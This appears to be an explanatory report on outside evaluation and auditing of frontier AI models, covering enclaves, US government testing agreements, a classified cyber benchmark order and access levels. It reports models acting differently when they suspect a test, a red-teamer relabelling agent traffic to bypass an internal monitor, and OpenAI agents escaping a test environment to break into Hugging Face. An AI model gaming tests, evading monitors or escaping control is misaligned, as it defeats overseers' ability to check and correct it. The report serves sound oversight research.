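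Participants in the 2024 pilot felt that the process had shown them too much technical detail. On the call, they brought up a simpler model, the lock icon that browsers show for an encrypted website, and Trask and colleagues have adopted this as their long-term goal. But the lock shows only that the connection is encrypted, not what the website does with visitors' data. A lock icon on the Gemini test would likewise have shown nothing about the code AVERI couldn't read, unless the icon's designers had required a full code review before it could appear.

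An AI model might eventually do some of the reviewing. *Auditor in a box* proposes running an open-source language model inside an enclave as the auditor, so that an outside organisation can repeatedly check a developer's internal practices. A model in the same setup could read the developer's secret code and report only whether it found a way for prompts to leak. However, the developer could rehearse on its own copy of the model, as it could with any open model used as a go-between.

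Developers may refuse double-blind tests because they can't monitor the evaluator's prompts for misuse. Google couldn't monitor AVERI's prompts, which was tolerable for a weak model and a trusted partner. *Auditor in a box* also proposes "ZDR-lite", a relaxed form of zero data retention in which the model in the enclave would do the monitoring and the customer could verify the limits on what it looks for. In the chemistry test, the model could alert the developer if the evaluator went outside the agreed subjects, without passing on any of the 1,000 questions.

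## Government agreements and classified testing

By May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that their developers had not released. By comparison, the 2026 enclave pilot ran two outside tests on one small closed model. CAISI gets access to unreleased models through written agreements with their developers. It is part of NIST, which also runs the face recognition tests. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Most of the documents call it CAISI.

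If an agreement is a contract, it can make it a breach for a developer to read the 1,000 chemistry questions or for an official to copy a model's weights, though it can't physically stop either of them. The agreement also affects what outsiders can later find out about the test.

### What a CRADA allows

The cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is the most closely defined of these agreements. Congress created it in 1986, and its rules are in section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code.

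A federal agency can authorise the director of one of its laboratories to sign a CRADA with almost any partner, including a company, a university, a foundation or a state government. The laboratory and the partner then carry out specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. Both may contribute staff, services, buildings, equipment and intellectual property. The partner may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. An ordinary purchase doesn't qualify, so an agency can't use a CRADA simply to buy a test. The agency must keep a record of every CRADA, but the section doesn't require it to publish that record.

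Suppose the developer of the closed model and a government laboratory work on the chemistry test under a CRADA. If one of the developer's engineers, working alone, invents a better filter for dangerous answers, the developer may keep the patent. In exchange, it normally gives the government a free licence to use the invention. If a government scientist made or helped make the invention, the laboratory may license or transfer the rights to the developer, and it must offer the developer an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. The government keeps a free licence in this case too. In exceptional cases, such as an unmet health or safety need, the government can make the developer license the invention to others.

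The secrecy rules depend on where the information came from. If the developer brings a trade secret to the project, such as the model's architecture, the government may not disclose it, and Congress set no end date for that duty. Information that the joint work produces gets weaker protection. If it would have been a trade secret or confidential business information had it come from a company, the laboratory's director may withhold it for up to five years after its creation, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on public access to government records. The agency can extend the period to up to 30 years for information, such as nuclear technology, that might take that long to reach the market.

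A finding about a model tested in May 2026 could therefore stay out of public records until May 2031, when few people may still use the model. But the director doesn't have to withhold anything, and the partners can agree to publish immediately.

Congress wrote these rules to protect commerce, so the longer period depends on how slowly a technology reaches the market, not on how much harm it could do. A question about making nerve agents will be just as dangerous in five years. A laboratory that wants to keep test questions secret for safety reasons needs another legal ground, such as classification.

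Two simpler documents often serve part of the same purpose. A memorandum of understanding records what organisations intend to do together, and usually isn't legally binding. A non-disclosure agreement is binding, but it covers only secrecy, so a developer could sign one and never supply a model.

| | CRADA | Memorandum of understanding | Non-disclosure agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Joint research | A record of shared plans | Keeping information secret |
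| Legally binding | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Inventions | Rules set by Congress | Only what the parties write in | Usually not covered |
| Keeping results from FOIA requests | Up to five years, at the director's choice | Ordinary FOIA exemptions only | Ordinary FOIA exemptions only |

A federal agency can't exempt records from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) by promising to keep them secret. Without a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), it has to rely on FOIA's ordinary exemptions, one of which covers trade secrets and confidential business information obtained from a company. That exemption would probably protect a developer's weights. It fits the government's own test results less well, because no company supplied them.

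### Which deals are CRADAs

The public documents use the term "CRADA" for only two of CAISI's partners, neither of which develops frontier models, so they don't establish that CAISI tests frontier models under CRADAs.

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* (2026). The agreement with OpenMined is also a CRADA, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI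 Evaluations* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* doesn't name a legal instrument for the agreements of May 5, 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

| Partner | Date of announcement | Public description |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024 | A memorandum of understanding with each |
| Scale AI | February 2025 | CRADA |
| OpenMined | March 2026 | CRADA |
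| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | "Agreements" |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, new terms | May 2026 | "Renegotiated" partnerships |

The May agreements could still be CRADAs. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work on test methods, datasets and procedures, which is the kind of research a CRADA covers, but a memorandum could describe the same plans. The difference matters because a company that has signed only a non-binding memorandum can stop supplying models without breaking a contract.

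NIST said that CAISI and its earlier partners had renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from the secretary of commerce. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies those partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither NIST nor MeriTalk says which terms changed, so it is unclear whether the companies now owe the government more or less access than before.

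The US Commerce Department took down its page on the May agreements, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's general website. The department gave no explanation, and The Next Web cautions that the deletion doesn't mean the testing has stopped.

Under their agreement, CAISI and OpenMined will study how to run evaluations when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. They will use PySyft, the OpenMined software used in both enclave pilots. The agreement doesn't give CAISI access to any developer's model. NIST says it wants to use the results in voluntary standards. The US government is paying some attention to technical protection, but its tests of frontier models began under a written promise, two years before the first double-blind test of a closed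 model.

### What developers give the testers

Under the 2024 memoranda, the US institute was to receive access to major new models before and after their release. By May 2026, NIST was reporting that developers frequently gave CAISI versions with safeguards weakened or removed.

Such versions are useful because a refusal hides what a model knows. Suppose the model answers 730 of the 1,000 chemistry questions correctly without its safeguards and 150 with them. An evaluator who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model knew little chemistry. The higher score indicates how much chemistry it knows, and the difference of 580 indicates how much the safeguards block in an ordinary conversation. A criminal who found a way around the safeguards would get closer to 730 correct answers.

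But a model without safeguards is also the version a criminal would most like to steal. The Next Web reports that several federal officials publicly doubted the government should have early access, because foreign spies might target it. NIST doesn't say whether CAISI receives the weights or only a connection to the developer's computers. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark, so a connection seems more likely in most cases.

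The May agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other parts of the government can take part. This goes further than the duties CAISI was given in 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, those duties included leading "unclassified evaluations", although the Commerce Department also wanted CAISI to work with defence and intelligence agencies.

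In principle, a classified computer system could protect the evaluator's questions very well, because the developer's staff couldn't read them without a security clearance. But the model would have to run on that system too, so the developer would have to trust the government with its weights, or the two sides would need an enclave inside the classified system. NIST hasn't explained how CAISI and the developers solve this problem.

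The count of more than 40 evaluations has similar gaps. It includes work on advanced models that remained unreleased, but NIST published no list of the evaluations. Forty evaluations might mean 40 models, or ten models that CAISI tested four times each. The count is good evidence that the agreements led to real testing, but it doesn't show how hard the tests were or how often a developer changed a model because of them.

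The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. Microsoft announced its agreements with the British and American bodies together. It plans to work with the UK institute to study dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. CRADAs exist only in US law, so the British agreement must take another form, which Microsoft doesn't specify. Funding may be the larger difference between the two bodies. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

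The two bodies often work together. They found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and NIST says the companies then published blog posts about the improvements they had made. Outsiders learned something useful from these posts, but the companies decided how much to disclose.

### What the public has seen

The US and UK institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. CAISI later reported on Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek in September 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so other researchers can download those models and try to repeat parts of the work. They can't do that with an unreleased American model, and for most of the 40-odd evaluations they don't know which model CAISI tested.

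CAISI's public reports became less frequent in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal article, based on unnamed sources, which reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on June 26 asking it to let CAISI publish where possible. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the secretary of commerce to justify the reported block. In November, the Associated Press stated without qualification that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

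That last statement is too sweeping, because the pause seems to have applied mainly to reports on individual models, and CAISI made at least one exception. In July, CAISI and the UK institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. Khanna quotes their finding that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. On November 24, CAISI asked the public to comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) Khanna also cites reports that CAISI had dropped its findings on censorship and propaganda from its latest reports on Chinese models, although its instructions in the AI Action Plan were to study these subjects and publish "as appropriate".

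The most detailed public result from a CAISI partnership since June came from Scale AI. On October 28, Scale introduced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that it developed under its CRADA. The government chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a question about how to make a protein could come from someone developing a useful material or a harmful one.

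Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. FedScoop reports that they typically got around 50% of the questions right and that the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2 points. If all 30 models had a true accuracy of 50%, the highest score would be about 54% on average, so luck can't explain the 67%. Luck could easily explain a gap of two or three points between the leading models.

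Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, was most surprised that the models often recognised that a question had a harmful use and answered it anyway. She had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models may weigh risks badly, or their developers may prefer them to answer ambiguous questions, since most people who ask how to make a protein have good reasons.

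Scale wants DualChem to help measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives a beginner. Accuracy alone can't measure that. A researcher would have to compare beginners who used the model with beginners who used only a search engine and textbooks. If the second group did almost as well as the first, the model would provide little uplift even if it scored 67%.

Scale says it holds out the benchmark's data so that models can't learn the answers in advance. But if Scale tested the closed models through their ordinary APIs, the models' developers received the questions. Scale also has a commercial interest in the result, since it builds tests as a business and has offered to produce more for the government. Still, the partners published overall results without releasing the test data, so a CRADA evidently doesn't have to keep all results secret for five years.

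### The order of June 2, 2026

A week before the Wall Street Journal's article, President Trump signed the executive order that reportedly prompted the pause. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a separate test for one danger, a model's ability to hack computers. The agencies in charge are the Treasury, the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects classified networks. They must consult the head of NIST but don't need his approval.

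Trump gave them 60 days to develop the following procedure:

1. The agencies create a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
3. A developer that is still working on a model can ask the government whether it will qualify.
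4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose partners that will get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

In the order, the 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public launch. News reports often describe them only as a period before the model's release. The government's access must also follow rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and non-disclosure, so a developer might sign something like a non-disclosure agreement.

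Developers can decline to take part, and Trump ruled out any mandatory licence for new models. But Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of having their models assessed. It quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who objects that the NSA will label models using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". He is right that the order contains no appeal procedure, and the order also states that nobody can use it to claim a right against the government in court.

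But the label has little effect by itself, because the order attaches no duties to it. The NSA would also find it hard to test an unreleased model without the developer's help. If the developer refused, the agency could still test the model after launch, either as a customer or by downloading the weights if they were public. It would then be too late to warn hospitals and banks before the launch.

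### What the government has built since

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official didn't say whether the classified benchmark was ready. That month, Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was helping carry out the order.

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft of the framework. On August 4, officials met companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Baffling* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting accepted the proposal, but that the administration had no plans to publish it. Much of the industry didn't know where the threshold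 was or who the trusted partners would be. A developer that has seen the framework can plan its releases around a 30-day review, while a smaller competitor has to guess whether it needs to.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the benchmarking process and that the threshold is also secret. The order doesn't classify the framework that developers are supposed to join, and many observers had expected to read it. Five weeks later, the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

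Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA and sued to get it. In September, the government handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in the pages beyond the names of two White House officials who had taken part in the discussions. The lawsuit continued.

These records can show when an official signed an order, which companies attended a meeting and that written plans exist, but not whether the NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability well or whether any developer has used the 30-day arrangement. That information would have to come from the agencies or the developers.

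### Should the benchmark be secret?

A test of hacking ability can itself be dangerous. A realistic task might ask a model to break into a widely used program through a flaw that its maker hasn't fixed. Anyone who read the task would learn about the flaw, and the reference solution would show them how to exploit it. The tasks might also reveal which methods the NSA knows. Publishing them would also cause the usual contamination problem. Budd wants CAISI to publish more, but he also praises the NSA's expertise and wants the two bodies to work together.

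Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, though. Epoch AI took 19 months to find the errors in FrontierMath, even though it had a reputation to protect. If the NSA used 100 hacking tasks with a threshold of 60, and ten of the tasks were broken and impossible to complete, a model that should have scored 65 would score about 58 or 59. It would not get the label, and nobody outside the NSA would know that the test had missed a dangerous model.

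Luck could produce the opposite mistake. If a model has a 58% chance of completing each of 100 working tasks, it will reach a threshold of 60 in about 38% of runs. Its developer could reasonably ask the NSA to repeat the test. But if the developer knows neither the number of tasks nor the threshold, it can't tell whether its model was close to the threshold.

Outsiders also have to trust that politics doesn't influence the result. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that closer ties might bring the centre more attention and money. Unstable leadership has made it harder for CAISI to resist pressure. Khanna notes that one director lost the job after four days in April and that his successor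 resigned in July.

The danger of the test items justifies keeping only the items themselves secret. NIST never showed companies the photographs in its face recognition tests, yet it published every developer's accuracy by name. The NSA could likewise publish how many tasks it uses, how it checks them for errors and how much scores vary between runs. It could also let reviewers with security clearances but no ties to the NSA do the kind of spot check that Rajore and colleagues propose. The reviewers would publish only the share of faulty tasks in their sample.

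Publishing the results is riskier than publishing the method. If the government announced that an open model had passed the hacking threshold, criminals would know which model to download. The government could delay such an announcement while software makers fixed their products. The framework, however, contains rules for companies, and the order doesn't classify it, so the danger of the hacking tasks is a poor reason to hide it. Deana El-Mallawany, who leads Protect Democracy's lawsuit, calls rules that only a few powerful people know "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". If the rules are confidential, a small developer could also release a powerful model because it didn't know that the government wanted to see it first.

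### Rules that bring in outsiders

The EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including access to its source code. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

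A developer that refuses to let CAISI test its model faces no comparable penalty. But the Commission's right to test doesn't determine where the test runs, and the risks depend on which technical means it chooses. Using an API would expose the Commission's questions, while deeper access could put the developer's weights at risk.

In the United States, outside auditing of AI companies is beginning by agreement. In September 2026, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards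 to apply.

Illinois has gone further with a law, adopted in July 2026, that according to the law firm Morrison Foerster is the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures without testing the model. That involves reading records and interviewing staff, and requires neither the weights nor a secret benchmark. An auditor who also wanted to test the model on the 1,000 chemistry questions would still have to agree with the developer on whose computer to run them.

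## Reviews and expert workshops: how much access outside evaluators get

Once a developer agrees to an outside evaluation, the two sides must settle what the evaluator may see, how long the evaluation may take and what the evaluator may publish. They usually do this in confidential contracts, so outsiders learn the terms mainly from reviews of published reports and from expert workshops. These sources mostly record judgements, and none reports an experiment that gave several teams different levels of access to the same model and counted what each team missed.

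### Access, information and time

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports, standards and research. They distinguish model access (what evaluators can do with the model), model information (what the developer tells them about it) and the time evaluators get. Evaluators often had very little time. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

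More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can also see the model's next-word probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact wording in a single pass, though not the chance of every paraphrase. Extra documents help less when evaluators have little time to read them.

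Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Outputs and written reasoning, including from versions without safeguards | Hidden instructions, outline of training topics, list and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Next-word probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens | Tool settings, detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
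| AL3 (white-box) | Activations, custom training methods, full access to the safety filters | Breakdown of the training data, full reports of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

By this standard, the Sonnet 4.5 evaluators had too little time even for AL1. Charnock and colleagues worked from public information, so developers may sometimes give evaluators more access than the levels suggest.

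### What "appropriate" means in the EU Code

The levels are also an attempt to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code says this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

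The Code is clearest about time. Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and a week is a quarter of that. Other parts of AL1 have to be inferred from the Code. For monitoring after release, Measure 3.5 requires companies to give evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues think the same probably applies before release, since the costs and risks are similar. A developer could reply that the drafters would have said so if they had meant it, and Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code leaves room for disagreement.

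"Best practice" is also a weak standard, because the Code defines it by what model providers generally accept. If most providers offer only black-box access, a provider that does the same can say it meets the standard.

The "state of the art" can change faster. In January, Charnock and colleagues placed activations in AL3 because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models. In May, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argued that evaluators looking for deception should already get activations as part of the state of the art. Apollo notes that the Code lists activations among what a developer's own evaluators may need, and wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the developer's staff used unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

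### A model that suspects a test

Apollo's main reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. Suppose a model deliberately answers some of the 1,000 chemistry questions wrongly when it suspects it is being tested. An evaluator's access level determines what they can find out about this.

At AL1, the evaluator can read the model's written reasoning and look for remarks such as "this may be a test". Anthropic found such remarks in Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning 0.8% of the time.

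At AL2, the evaluator has more control over what the model generates and can test whether suspecting a test changes its behaviour. In a joint project, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Charnock and colleagues don't list editing a model's reasoning at any level, but it fits AL2 best. An AL1 evaluator who measured 13.2% would have seen little more than half the rate that appeared after the passages were removed.

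At AL3, the evaluator can look for suspicion that the model never writes down. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, using probes, which are small detectors that read a model's activations, and a tool that puts activations into words. Anthropic found unwritten suspicion 6.5% of the time, which would be about 65 cases in 1,000 transcripts, compared with eight in which the model wrote its suspicion down. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

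A detector can be wrong, and a model may represent the idea of a test without acting on it. Anthropic was also studying its own model, so the results don't show how often an outside team with AL3 access would reach a different verdict. Apollo, which evaluates models for deception, would benefit from wider access. Even so, the o3 experiment is fairly strong evidence that reading outputs alone can lead to the wrong conclusion about a model's behaviour.

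It also supports the argument of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024), which warned that evaluators can try only a small share of possible inputs, that their choice of inputs biases the results, and that they may misread why a model gave an answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few got early or privileged access, and grey-box or white-box access was rare.

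### What developers fear

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but can't replace it, partly because internal teams know their systems better. Developers also worry about security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out these concerns for a taskforce run by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. It draws on 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers, and on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Google supported the project.

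The taskforce named seven risks:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy of the model.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone changes the model, for example by adding a hidden backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets around the safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone leaks sensitive material by mistake.
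- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** a login still works after the evaluation ends.

The report's matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The report's summary refers to six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows, including separate rows for reading and changing a model's internals.

The matrix rates ordinary querying as a medium risk for model theft, meaning that it helps an attacker but isn't the main route. That rating looks too high for a short test with a limit on queries. In a method called distillation, an attacker sends a model a huge number of prompts and trains a copy on the answers. In 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have done this to its models. But at 1,000 tokens per answer, the chemistry test would yield only a million tokens, which is far too little to reproduce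 a frontier model. Any customer can collect that much once the model is on sale.

Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as a high risk for model theft, because anyone who can read all the weights can copy the model exactly. But the same rating covers an evaluator who sees only a few activations, which aren't enough to copy the model. They call their ratings indicative, and a developer that took this one literally might refuse a fairly safe request.

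They suggest that, to prevent theft, the developer keep the weights in an enclave, block exports and add a hidden watermark to the model's outputs. The developer and evaluator would together allow access only for the agreed test, log and review sessions, and screen the evaluator's staff. Their contract would protect the developer's intellectual property and require the destruction of data afterwards. The developer would also review the pattern of queries to prevent anyone from reconstructing the model's capabilities.

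Some of these controls, such as session logs and query reviews, would expose a private test. The taskforce lists seven risks to the model, or to other people through it, but does not include the theft of the evaluator's questions. A neutral party that both sides trust could keep the logs and open them only in a dispute.

The report by Hurel and colleagues contains few examples of evaluators causing harm. They say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that many of their examples come from settings other than evaluations. In the closest case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good reason not to hand out weights, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous it is to let evaluators use a model that stays on the developer's machines.

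### Clean rooms, clean teams and desks at the developer

Other industries have long let outsiders read secrets without keeping copies. Before a merger, companies may share sensitive information in a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space where every visit is recorded and nobody can remove material. Only a group called a clean team may see the information, and the companies keep its members away from decisions that the information could improperly influence. In an AI evaluation, a clean team could study a model's architecture as long as its members didn't also advise a rival developer.

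Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically and give each evaluator only the access their job requires. A non-disclosure agreement gives the developer a legal claim if an evaluator reveals confidential information, but it can't guarantee secrecy. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's confidential report on a data breach.

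*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) recommends going further and giving evaluators desks in the developer's offices. The evaluators would use company laptops and have roughly the same access as staff who do similar work. The developer could supervise them and stop them from taking files away, but they would still remember what they saw, so the paper also suggests a waiting period before they can join a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

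In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system decided which traffic to monitor by checking whether it came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The finding is one of the few measured results in this literature, and an evaluator who only sent prompts through an API would have been very unlikely to discover the flaw.

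On-site work protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. If the chemists put their 1,000 questions on a laptop that the developer manages, the developer may be able to read them, even if the laptop stays in a locked room. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that also prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests.

### The glass-box design

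*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a "de facto glass-box" architecture that would let the evaluator study a model's internals while protecting both sides. It combines an enclave with a standard interface for internal signals and controls on what leaves the machine.

An evaluator could use a probe on the model's activations to look for suspicion that the model doesn't put in writing during the chemistry test. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 activations per token, and each activation takes two bytes to store. The activations for 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would take up about 1.3 terabytes. If the evaluator ran the probe inside the enclave, only a yes or no for each answer would have to leave, or 125 bytes in total. A developer would find that much easier to approve than releasing the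 activations.

The egress rules would also have to limit the number of runs, because a dishonest evaluator's "probe" could report bits of the weights instead.

The proposal includes a threat model and three ways to deploy the system, which differ in whom the parties must trust. The evaluation layer is still a design. The underlying hardware is fast enough for this work, despite the delays that Pour Demain measured, but attacks on it have succeeded, which makes it hard to agree with the paper that it is ready for production. The paper recommends a pilot facility, which could show whether developers would approve the interface for a model they want to keep secret.

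### AVERI's assurance levels

Deep access doesn't guarantee a reliable conclusion about a company. An auditor might examine a public chatbot thoroughly and find it safe, while the company's staff use a stronger model with no filters. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error if the auditor then mistakenly extends the correct finding about the chatbot to the whole company. Their four AI Assurance Levels, proposed by AVERI with researchers from many other organisations, describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

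| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also defeats the monitoring |
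| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor checks them by repeating some internal tests, interviewing staff and comparing the audited model with the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor can inspect all the company's activities. At AAL-4, the auditor should be able to catch a company that is trying to cheat, which would require measures such as unannounced visits and taking hardware apart to look for tampering.

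The AAL names are easy to confuse with AL1 to AL3, and the two scales don't line up exactly. An AAL-1 auditor normally gets the model's raw scores for possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. A company and an auditor who agreed on "level 1" could therefore expect different access.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They want more auditing, and both the dates and the costs are their own estimates. They call the costs very uncertain.

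### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for money has a reason to judge it leniently. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the findings, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again. The Enron and Wirecard scandals showed how badly financial auditing can fail when auditors depend on a few large clients. At AAL-3, an auditor would have to be funded by someone other than the company it audits.

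In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is often considered a threat to the auditor's independence. If all clients paid the same fees, an AI auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%. Few companies build frontier models, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher. An auditor could also rely less on each client by taking on other work, but consulting for the companies it audits would create a new conflict of interest.

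Depending on a developer for access may be as serious a problem for evaluators as depending on it for money. Even an evaluator with charitable funding needs the developer to invite it back. A long-term contract with fixed access rights would reduce this dependence, since the developer couldn't end the work after one unfavourable report.

### Who may publish and who may redact

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated an incident at OpenAI in July and August 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to extra visits to clear up questions about early drafts. They couldn't query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they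 left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The investigators could describe the agreed scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. This right is very broad because nearly everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public. The published report does explain the significance of the redactions.

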